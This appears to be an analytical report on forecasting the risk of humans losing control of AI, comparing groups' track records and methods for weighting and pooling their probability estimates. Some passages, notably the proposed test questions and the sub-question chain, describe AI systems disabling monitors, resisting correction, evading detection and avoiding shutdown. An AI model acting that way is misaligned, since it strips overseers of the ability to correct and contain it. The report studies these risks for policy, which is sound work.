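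Neither sceptics nor worried experts can claim that the people with the best short-run records share their view of the danger. This also weakens the case for trusting the low estimates of AI risk given by the tournament's best predictors of other people's forecasts. That case assumed that their skill would extend to predicting events, but the people who predicted events well did not give especially low estimates.

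A modest link could still exist. With at most 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.15 to 0.15. Luck also affects accuracy scores, which pulls measured correlations towards zero. If luck caused half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.21.

The accuracy scores also cover everything from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence on whether people who underestimated AI specifically also underestimated its dangers. Researchers could test this by scoring each participant on the AI questions alone, recording whether each forecast was too high or too low, and comparing the results with that person's 2022 estimate of AI risk. They would need more than four AI questions to do it well. More will have outcomes in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will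 by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Expert types that agreed and were wrong together

LEAP's panel includes computer scientists, economists, people working in the AI industry and researchers at policy organisations. Murphy and colleagues compared these groups in pairs on every question in the first three surveys where one answer clearly implied more AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the groups did not differ systematically, despite the popular belief that economists doubt AI and company employees are enthusiastic about it.

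The same people appear in many of the comparisons, so the comparisons are not independent. If they were, 32 would be too many to comfortably attribute to chance, at about 2.6 standard deviations above the expected number. The groups are also small. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. With about 60 people in each group, a comparison will usually detect only differences of at least half a standard deviation. Smaller differences between fields may well exist, but they would matter less than differences between individuals, because disagreement between forecasters accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts and field explained very little of it.

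Economists and AI specialists also gave similar median forecasts for the American economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 academic economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (numbers from Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with about 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts by government agencies and private firms.

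Two groups can have the same median forecast and still disagree about extreme outcomes. Suppose that 90 of 100 AI specialists expect growth of 2.5% and ten expect 15%, while all 100 economists expect 2.5%. Both medians are 2.5%, but only the AI group includes people who expect AI to transform the economy. In 2022 the AI experts and superforecasters disagreed by about tenfold on the chance of a year with growth above 15%. Such extremes matter more for loss of control than the typical forecast does. The growth forecasts cannot be scored until the years they cover have passed, so for now we can tell only whether the groups agree.

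Some of LEAP's forecasts about AI capabilities can already be checked.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 60% by 2040 | Solved in September 2026 |
| Best AI score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% within weeks of the survey's close in December 2025 |

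The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, only one of which had been solved when LEAP asked about them. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving another by 2040, and AI did so only a year after the survey. The forecast looks respectable on whether AI would succeed, but it gave little chance of success so soon. At a constant rate, 60% by 2040 implies about a 6% chance in the first year. Most experts presumably expected AI to improve, which would put more of the chance in later years, so their real forecast for 2026 was probably lower still.

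The programming result is less clear-cut. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems, which a reader pointed out was five out of 15. Even so, the model reached in weeks a score that the median expert had expected to take five years.

Only 23% of the experts had expected AI to reach 90% on FrontierMath by 2030. The forecasts of computer scientists and industry staff did not stand apart from those of economists and policy researchers, so neither group had generally seen the advance coming. LEAP's results therefore show that all the expert groups, including people who work in AI, shared a bias toward underestimating AI. Members of the public were further off, with a median forecast of 50%.

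### Scoring by group in 2026

In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared a wider set of forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd, a writer on the LEAP panel who was more bullish than most panellists, had forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026.

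Superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem of the Millennium kind was about 2054, which was about 28 years too late. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance by 2040, which implies even odds by around 2037 if the chance per year is constant. The surveys differed in wording and came about nine months apart, so the 17-year gap is only a rough comparison. But the AI researchers apparently expected the result later than LEAP's panel, which included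 economists and policy researchers.

Todd's judgment that company leaders erred "only a little" is generous. The suggested correction is that whatever they said would happen in six months would take six to 18. At the upper end, this triples the time, so a forecast of AGI in three years would become one of nine. Company leaders' loose public statements are also harder to score than probabilities on a defined question, and someone judging them afterwards has a lot of freedom in choosing which to count. Leaders may know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors expect fast progress.

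One safety-focused group, the AI Futures Project, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Its scenario *AI 2027* described how AI might develop into superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 they had raised this to about 75%. At 75%, a year of the scenario's progress takes 16 months. Todd notes that the scenario described the path its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Scoring it as a median forecast therefore exaggerates their error.

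Another group worried about AI made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and posts on X, on forecasts for the end of 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad effects, whereas 38% of the machine-learning authors in the 2023 survey gave at least 10%. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research, but too high on one programming test (they forecast 88% and the result was 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% and 82%). They expected the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to be $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

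These scores suggest that accuracy followed how fast people already expected AI to progress more closely than it followed their profession. People who expected fast progress would score better in any period of surprisingly fast progress, whether or not they had better judgment. If language models had stalled in 2025, the same forecasters would rank in roughly the reverse order. Optimists about hydrogen looked foolish for a similar reason. Todd attributes the forecasts that were too slow, including those in Todd's own earlier articles, partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Whether it lasted affected many forecasts at once, much like the four linked questions in the tournament.

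Within Epoch's sample, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. If expecting human-level AI early were a sign of insight, the first group should have been more accurate in a year of unusually rapid progress.

Superforecasters may also have already corrected their tendency to underestimate the pace of AI progress, since their dates for AGI and for eight-hour software tasks are now earlier than the experts'. Their median forecast for when AI would beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

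Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to calling this answer bullish. It points out that many superforecasters expected AI to win because of how the test works. The test compares AI with human scores from 2024, includes many questions about weather, sports and financial data, and gives several AI systems a new attempt every two weeks. The company has an interest in this argument, but the distinction is useful, because a person can expect AI to pass a test early and still think that passing it means little.

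### Security officials' overconfidence

Forecasts on subjects other than AI are far better documented. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), the largest study of national security officials, covers 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials made these judgments while attending four military education programmes. In most classes more than 90% of people took part, so self-selection had little influence on the results. The officials estimated the chance that statements about world affairs were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

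They were heavily overconfident. When they said a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time, and when they said 10%, it was true 32% of the time. When they claimed certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have gotten by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Nearly all (96%) would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain.

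They also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were judging. In one experiment, Friedman asked half the participants for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this type they added up to 110%.

This bias matters for the national security respondents' 33% median for loss of control within ten years, because that question also presented a single possibility. If it inflated answers by about five points, as Friedman's questions did, the unbiased figure would be nearer 28%. But Friedman also advises officials to correct for overconfidence by treating an unlikely outcome as closer to 40% than to 10%, which would raise the figure. Applied to the same officials' estimates of human extinction, which were mostly below 1%, that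 advice would give an absurdly high number. The statements in Friedman's surveys were true fairly often, while human extinction has never happened, so the same size of correction can't be assumed for extinction estimates.

Overconfidence could explain why answers about loss of control clustered towards both ends of the scale. Overconfident people give more extreme probabilities than their knowledge supports, whichever opinion they hold.

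Friedman's results do not show that security officials are worse than anyone else, since 775 people recruited online were about as overconfident on one of the same surveys. Volunteers in the forecasting tournaments that produced the superforecasters were much less overconfident, but they had practice and feedback. The officials answered quickly and from intuition, and two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved their average score from 0.291 to 0.274. Other researchers found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident in 1,514 forecasts they had made as part of their jobs. The national security respondents answered over 70 questions in a survey, which is closer to Friedman's setting than to an analyst's normal work.

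### Expertise in long-range forecasts

Most questions about AI risk have a 2100 deadline, so long-range accuracy is especially important. There is a little evidence about it. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and, in 1997 only, which borders would change over the next five, ten and 25 years. They counted people as specialists if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity.

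Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on border changes, where specialists had no short-run advantage. This gives some support to the idea that short-run skill carries over to longer forecasts on the same subject. AI experts beat superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, so they may keep an advantage in longer forecasts of AI capabilities. Whether people could control a very capable AI system is a different subject, which may be more like border changes than weapons programmes. Specialists know how to look for the facilities and materials a weapons programme needs, but a border can change after a political collapse that nobody foresaw.

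In Tetlock's earlier work on forecasts with deadlines of up to five years, experts struggled to beat people from other fields, even on their own subjects. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from past rates on leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators. The research did not show that experts do no better than chance, although some reviewers drew that conclusion.

Tetlock and colleagues suspected that specialists exaggerate the risks they study, because a greater danger makes their work more important. They expected experts on nuclear weapons to overestimate how far the weapons would spread, and experts on identity politics to overestimate border conflicts. The same reasoning would apply to AI safety researchers, whose field also attracts people who are already worried. In the 2022 tournament, specialists in both nuclear war and AI gave higher extinction risks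 than superforecasters did, a result equally consistent with the specialists exaggerating and with their being right.

The long-range study is weak evidence for any of this. It lists among its limitations small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and rushed participants. In a test of how much the scores depended on single events, the experts' advantage grew when Iran was counted as having obtained a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared when a nuclear war was assumed to have happened. Any future scoring of forecasts about loss of control will have the same weakness, because whether one event happens will determine nearly all of the result.

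### From slow forecasts to low risk estimates

The best-established bias in AI forecasts is underestimating AI capabilities, which experts in every field did. There is weaker evidence that superforecasters are slower than AI experts. They were slower from 2022 to 2025, but on linked questions, and by 2026 they had overtaken the experts on several forecasts. Overconfidence is well established in people generally, including security officials, but not as a bias specific to that profession. It is only a suspicion that safety researchers overestimate danger, because nobody has compared their accuracy with that of other machine-learning researchers on the same settled questions.

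Forecasters who underestimated AI progress have some reason to raise their estimates of risk. One who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2100, and then learns that it is certain to arrive by then, should double their estimate of catastrophe from it. But in 2022 the superforecasters' risk estimates stayed well below the AI experts' even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. To close the rest of the gap, the superforecasters would have to think AGI itself much more dangerous, and AI scores on mathematics tests are little evidence of whether they should.

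Fast progress can raise the estimate further by leaving less time for safeguards, but surprising progress can also lower it. Suppose a forecaster thought in 2022 that any AI able to solve a Millennium Prize problem could probably also escape human control. Such an AI now exists and people still control it, so the forecaster should conclude that mathematical ability is a poorer guide to danger than they thought. Someone who had always expected the danger to begin at a much higher level of ability would learn nothing from this.

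Epoch's survey comes closest to scoring forecasts of danger itself, because its questions included whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The forecasters gave a 65% chance that the company would raise its rating for model autonomy, which covered abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown, from low to medium. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. OpenAI raised both. The forecasters overestimated public concern, with a median forecast that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

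Both errors imply more danger than these forecasters expected, since AI systems became useful to weapon-makers sooner and the public was slower to worry. They also bear on the superforecasters' low estimates, which partly assume that people will respond to warnings in time. But they are only two answers from a single year, and the first concerns misuse, not AI systems escaping control. Public attention has also grown since then, as the reaction to the September 2026 resignation post showed. If a forecaster underestimated AI progress, an aggregator could reasonably raise their estimate of AI risk a few-fold to correct for it. That would not resolve the larger disagreement over whether people could keep control of advanced AI systems once they exist, a question on which no forecaster has a record of being right.

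## Weighting: how to combine forecasts from neighbouring fields

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a loss of control still has to act on some probability. Whoever combines the forecasts (the aggregator) must choose a rule for combining them and a weight for each group. These choices alone can more than double the combined probability.

The example below uses four estimates, 0.4%, 3%, 5% and 25%, which are close to the medians from superforecasters, the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, machine-learning researchers and AI safety leaders, respectively. Those groups answered different questions, but for illustration the example treats the figures as answers to a single question about one event.

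### Three rules

The arithmetic mean of the four estimates is 8.35%, and the median is 4%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 25% becomes 0.333. Multiplying the four odds together and taking the fourth root gives (0.00402 × 0.0309 × 0.0526 × 0.333)^¼ = 0.0384, which converts to a probability of about 3.7%.

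| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups equal | 8.35% | 4% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters count double | 6.8% | 3% | 2.4% |
| Safety leaders count double | 11.7% | 5% | 5.6% |

Replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean of odds divides the combined forecast by 2.3. Even doubling one group's weight never changes either average by more than a factor of about 1.6.

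The rules also respond differently to extreme answers. The safety leaders' 25% accounts for three-quarters of the arithmetic mean, while the superforecasters' figure barely affects it. If the superforecasters said one in a million instead of 0.4%, the mean would fall only to 8.25%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 3.7% to 0.5%, and the median would stay at 4%.

Each rule is correct in some situations. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026), averaging probabilities is right when the estimates describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. An aggregator who believes that one of the four groups understands AI risk, but can't tell which, is in that situation. Each group's weight is then the probability that it is the one that understands AI risk.

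*Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that averaged probabilities stay consistent with one another. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the probabilities gives each event one-third. The geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, which adds up to about 97%.

The arithmetic mean also suits spending decisions. A safeguard that would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster is worth $20 billion by the superforecasters' estimate and $1,250 billion by the safety leaders'. Its average value across the four groups is $417.5 billion, which is also its value at the arithmetic mean probability of 8.35%. The geometric mean of odds gives a value of about $185 billion, so a safeguard costing $300 billion would be worth buying under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric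 mean.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense than the arithmetic mean of probabilities if all the groups have the same evidence and misjudge it by random factors, so that an estimate ten times too high is as likely as one ten times too low. It also gives more influence to confident low estimates, which are sometimes right. One reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person who puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket seem worth buying. Another reader pointed out that on yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median and the average of log odds (equivalent to the geometric mean of odds) consistently beat the average of probabilities.

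The median is the safest choice when some answers are probably careless or mistaken, and it suits hundreds of survey responses better than four group estimates. With only four, it ignores how far apart the highest and lowest estimates are, and the size of that disagreement is the aggregator's main problem.

All three rules give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, but the right answer can lie outside that range. If two experts start at 10% and separate pieces of evidence move each of them to 25%, someone with both pieces should be at 50%. Tammet and colleagues note that moving the average log odds further from even odds has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Multiplying the average log odds by 1.5 would lower the 3.7% estimate to about 0.7%. This makes sense when forecasters hold different evidence, but the four groups here have mostly read the same arguments and seen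 the same experiments.

Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that the tournament's figures don't show that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates. People may be poor at telling very small risks apart, in which case even 0.4% could be far too high. The most worried experts may also have been too busy to take part, which would make the experts' figure too low.

The arithmetic mean is the best default for a spending decision, because the groups disagree mainly about which account of AI is right. The aggregator should publish the other two figures beside it, since someone who thinks the safety leaders' 25% comes mostly from selection has good reason to prefer them.

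### Cooke's classical model

An aggregator can set weights by testing the experts rather than by judgment. The best-developed method is the classical model of Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from the same field, usually 10 to 15, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.

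The calibration score measures how well an expert's stated percentiles match the true values. Over 20 test questions, about one true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The test statistic is 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in each of these bins, and p is the expected share. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance.

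An expert with 2, 8, 9 and 1 true values in the four bins would score about 0.83. An overconfident expert, whose ranges were too narrow, might have 4, 6, 6 and 4 and would score about 0.006.

The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with an even spread of probability over all plausible values. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, except that experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. If the overconfident expert's information score were 2 and the well-calibrated expert's were 1, the products would be 0.012 and 0.83, and the well-calibrated expert would get almost 99% of the weight. Calibration largely determines the weights because it often varies by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information varies much less.

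To compare performance weights with equal weights fairly, researchers set the performance weights using some of the test questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 professional studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights, and performance weights did better in 26. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. They also shuffled the answers among panel members at random and found that chance could not explain the differences between experts in the original panels.

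This count overstates how useful the result is for loss of control. Performance weighting won because it gave narrower ranges, but a forecast of loss of control is a single probability, with no range to narrow. Its average calibration score was 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.54 for equal weights. Most of the favourable evidence also comes from Cooke and co-workers, who used the model's own score.

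Earlier tests by other researchers gave mixed results. In one, performance weights did better in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke argue that such tests were biased because they removed one question at a time, which shifts weight towards experts who got that question wrong. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues conclude in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, from a case study on the Great Barrier Reef, that performance weights can improve a forecast but are not guaranteed to.

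The method can also fail badly when the whole panel is poorly calibrated. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) reanalysed a study in which 15 experts answered 21 test questions about political violence, a subject close to the work of national security professionals. All 15 had calibration scores below 0.001. The standard method still gave 98% of the weight to the highest scorer, so the combined forecast was essentially that one person's opinion.

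### Test questions for loss of control

Nobody can write a test question about a permanent loss of control and learn the answer in time to use it. However, organisers could ask about the abilities that a forecast of it depends on. Hemming and colleagues advise that test questions should draw on the same knowledge as the main question, use the same format, be neither easy to guess nor hopelessly hard, and preferably concern future events. Some questions that would meet most of these conditions are:

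- For AI researchers: in what share of trials will the next leading model disable a monitor that its instructions told it to leave alone, on a named public test?
- For security specialists: how many hours will pass between the next publicly documented break-in by an AI agent and its discovery?
- For officials: how many days will pass between a developer's disclosure of such an incident and the first formal action by a government?

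A few dozen questions of this kind, with answers arriving within months, would show who understands the parts of the problem, but not who can judge an unprecedented disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how hard it is to check forecasts of catastrophes that have never happened. Near misses could serve as substitutes, but public records of them are poor, and companies tend to publicise their successes more than failures.

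The questions would also be related, since a surprisingly capable model could change the answers to all of them. Calleo found that the 18 to 21 test questions in each of three social-science studies carried about as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. In simulations with strongly related questions, the standard calibration score wrongly failed up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%. It could also wrongly fail panels that were all surprised by the speed of AI progress.

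Weighting forecasters by accuracy would also leave the pooled estimate of long-run risk almost unchanged, because accuracy on the 2022 tournament's settled questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of that risk. A weighted average differs from the simple average by the covariance between weights and estimates divided by the average weight, and here that covariance is close to zero. Weighting also makes the pooled estimate less stable, because it then depends on fewer people. In the political violence panel, the weights reduced 15 experts to the equivalent of about one.

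Performance weights therefore have no demonstrated benefit for the headline probability of loss of control. They could still help with narrower questions for which real test questions exist, and weights based only on accuracy about AI might give a different result.

### Why headcount is a bad weight

Combining forecasts helps on ordinary questions. On the tournament's settled questions, the median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The gain comes from errors cancelling out, so it depends on people making different mistakes.

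The formula used earlier for linked questions, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), also gives the number of independent forecasters that n people count as, if they are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is the variance of one person's error divided by this number. With r = 0.5, 100 people count as about two independent forecasters. Adding more people hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1 ÷ r. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind for sources with correlated errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

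This matters because the surveys differ so much in size. The table weights the four illustrative estimates first by the number of people who answered the original questions, and then by the effective number of respondents, assuming a correlation of 0.2 within every group.

| Group | Estimate | People | Share by headcount | Effective number | Share by effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 5% | 1,321 | 88% | 5.0 | 26% |
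| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 88 | 6% | 4.8 | 25% |
| AI safety leaders | 25% | 59 | 4% | 4.7 | 25% |
| Tournament AI experts | 3% | 29 | 2% | 4.4 | 23% |
| **Arithmetic mean** | | | 5.5% | | 8.3% |

Weighting by headcount gives nearly the same figure as the machine-learning researchers' forecast, simply because Grace's team sent far more invitations. If forecasts within each group are even modestly correlated, the four groups get about equal weight.

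Nobody has measured r for forecasts of AI risk, and surveys alone are not enough to do so. The spread of answers within a group shows how much individuals differ, but an error shared by the whole group cannot be seen until the outcome is known. If individual errors and the shared error both have a standard deviation of 20 points, r is 0.5 even though the group's members disagree widely. The correlation may also differ between groups. People who attend the same small meetings and read the same memos probably share more errors than authors spread across a large research field. If r were 0.5 for the safety leaders and 0.1 for the machine-learning researchers, the safety leaders would count as about two people and the researchers as about ten, so the researchers should then get about five times the weight.

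Data on real crowds suggest that shared errors are common. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) examined forecasts of the American economy from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Simulated crowds of unbiased forecasters beat most of their members almost every time, but the real crowds had only a moderate advantage. The real crowds' errors also tended to be larger when their members disagreed more, which is a bad sign for a subject on which estimates run from below 1% to 95%.

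### Weighting by sub-question

Giving each field equal weight still counts a security official's opinion about how AI systems behave as heavily as an AI researcher's. An alternative is to divide the question into parts and give each part to the people who know it best. AI researchers would forecast whether systems will resist correction, security specialists whether operators would detect and contain one that did, and officials how institutions would react. Superforecasters would supply base rates, such as how often organisations fail to remove an intruder from their own networks, and combine the parts into one forecast.

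With this method, nobody has to estimate a step outside their own field, as they would if each person estimated all six of Carlsmith's premises. The table shows an invented example for a permanent loss of control by 2050.

| Step | Who estimates it | Ignoring the other steps | Assuming the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A powerful AI system resists correction | AI researchers | 30% | 30% |
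| Operators fail to detect and contain it | Security specialists | 20% | 30% |
| Governments and companies never regain control | Officials | 25% | 44% |
| **All three** | | 1.5% | 4.0% |

The two totals differ because the steps depend on one another. Suppose developers and governments are equally likely to be careful or careless. If they are careful, the chances of the three steps are 10%, 5% and 5%. If they are careless, the chances are 50%, 35% and 45%. The averages are 30%, 20% and 25%, as in the third column. But once a system has resisted correction, the chance that developers and governments are careless rises from 50% to 83%, so containment is more likely to fail. If containment does fail, that chance rises to 97%. Security specialists and officials who overlook this will give forecasts that are too low, and the total will be too low by a factor of 2.6.

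Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume that their parts are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at evading detection. Estimating every dependence becomes impractical as parts are added, because a model with five parts has ten pairs and one with ten parts has 45. This is a reason to use three or four broad parts rather than a long list.

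Experts may also let judgments from outside their field affect their estimates. A security specialist who doubts that AI systems will ever resist correction may give a low chance of failed containment for that reason. The doubt then counts twice, once in the AI researchers' estimate and again in the specialist's. Organisers should therefore ask the specialist to assume that a system is already resisting and to estimate only what would happen next. They can collect the specialist's overall estimate separately, so that people who reject the premise can record their doubt.

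Some questions do not clearly belong to one field. Detecting an AI system that is hiding its behaviour, for example, requires knowledge of both neural networks and intrusions. The workshop participants thought few people knew both AI and the relevant field. They suggested superforecasters as a partial substitute, but could not say whether generalists would be accurate on such technical steps.

The chain also covers only one route to losing control. It leaves out gradual handover, for example, in which no system has to resist anything. A complete estimate would add up the probabilities of several routes and subtract any overlap, so leaving some out makes the total too low. The workshop participants similarly thought that many existing risk models produce lower bounds.

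These weaknesses make the method a poor replacement for the headline estimates, but it is still a good check on them. If the parts combine to 4% and a group's headline estimate is 25%, whoever is combining the forecasts can ask the group which step it thinks the others got wrong. Most people can answer that more usefully than a request to justify a single number.

### How existing projects combine forecasts

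The Forecasting Research Institute mostly avoids the problem of weighting fields by reporting a separate median for each group. This preserves the disagreement, but a reader who needs one number must choose the weights. Karger advises readers to check whether their decision changes when they replace one group's figure with another's. The economist Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether the returns to scientific research are worth the risks, and the result depended heavily on whether he used the superforecasters' or the experts' figures. Karger thinks such a result should make readers less certain about the decision.

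The MIT panel combined all its experts' answers. This effectively weighted each field by how many of its members took part, so the few government officials had little influence.

The panel also used repeated rounds, the core of the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Hemming and colleagues describe a similar method, the IDEA protocol. Experts investigate a question, estimate privately, discuss everyone's estimates, and estimate privately again. The organisers then combine the results, usually with equal weights. In the Great Barrier Reef study, 58 experts in eight groups used the protocol to forecast 13 measurements, and discussion improved the final answers.

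Discussion can also make a group less accurate. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment in which people who could see one another's predictions gave more similar answers. Sharing information corrects individual mistakes but raises r. An aggregator who keeps the first-round answers can see how much of the final agreement came from discussion.

Engineers and security analysts more often pool whole distributions. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) asks specialists for a median and a 90th percentile for how well a security control works, fits a curve to each person's answers and mixes the curves. If half of the specialists think a control nearly always works and half think it rarely does, the mixture keeps both possibilities, whereas an average would suggest it works about half the time. Averaging can also mislead for other quantities. Cooke and colleagues describe 48 experts who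 estimated how many of 11,277 beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella, when the answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200.

That security model weights specialists by their self-rated expertise, though by the paper's own account its arithmetic on those ratings isn't strictly valid. The evidence for self-rating is also weak. Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience and peers' opinions rarely identify the person who will outperform the group.

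Some projects now add simulated experts, language models that play the role of specialists. They cost little to run, and Jackson and colleagues cite work in which their estimates agreed well with human ones. For loss of control, though, the method is circular, because the models are estimating the danger of systems like themselves. An aggregator should report their answers separately and exclude them from the total until they have a track record on comparable questions.

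### Should adjacent-field experts get full weight?

An adjacent-field expert, such as a security official asked how AI systems will behave, knows a subject that bears on part of the question. The argument for giving such people full weight is that less accurate forecasters can improve an average if they make different mistakes. Suppose the home field's combined forecast has an expected squared error of 1 and the adjacent field's has an expected squared error of 2. If the errors are unrelated, equal weights reduce the expected squared error to (1 + 2) ÷ 4 = 0.75. The best weights, two-thirds for the home field and one-third for the adjacent field, give 0.67.

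Combining forecasts from two fields helps less as their errors become more correlated. Equal weights are worse than using the home field alone once the correlation exceeds about 0.35, and above about 0.71 the adjacent field should get no weight. Superforecasters and subject experts erred in the same direction on the 2022 tournament's questions about four AI tests and two climate technologies. Those six questions are too few to estimate a correlation, but they suggest it is well above zero.

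Officials may also have learned most of what they know about AI from AI researchers, directly or through the press. Counting the officials' answers in full would then count the researchers' views twice. Specialists sometimes have an advantage too, as nuclear experts did in forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and AI experts did on the tournament's AI questions.

However, forecasters from other fields are the main check on self-selection within the home field. LEAP also found that a forecaster's field explained very little of the variation in forecasts.

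The most defensible compromise is to give experts from adjacent fields full weight on the steps they know and less weight elsewhere. On how AI systems behave, the adjacent fields could reasonably share a quarter of the total weight, because their errors are probably very similar. On how institutions react, AI researchers are the adjacent field and should get less weight. Every field should count equally for the overall probability of loss of control, since nobody has a record of forecasting it well.

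Getting probabilities from senior officials may be harder than deciding how much weight to give them. At a June 2026 panel described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Philip Tetlock said that high-status forecasters have little incentive to give explicit probabilities, since they could lose status by being wrong. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, said that disaster managers judge success by how much harm they avoid. Officials may therefore find it easier to estimate how a response would go than whether a disaster will happen. Keeping their answers confidential would reduce the risk to their reputations.

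### A procedure

An aggregator who needs a probability of loss of control could proceed as follows.

1. Start from the decision and work out the probability at which it would change. A $10 billion safeguard that halves the chance of a $10 trillion disaster pays for itself if that chance is above 0.2%. All four illustrative estimates exceed this, so no weighting is needed. If the safeguard costs $300 billion, the threshold is 6% and weighting matters.
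2. Ask every group the same question, with the same definition, deadline and instructions. Until someone does this, combine only answers to closely matched questions.
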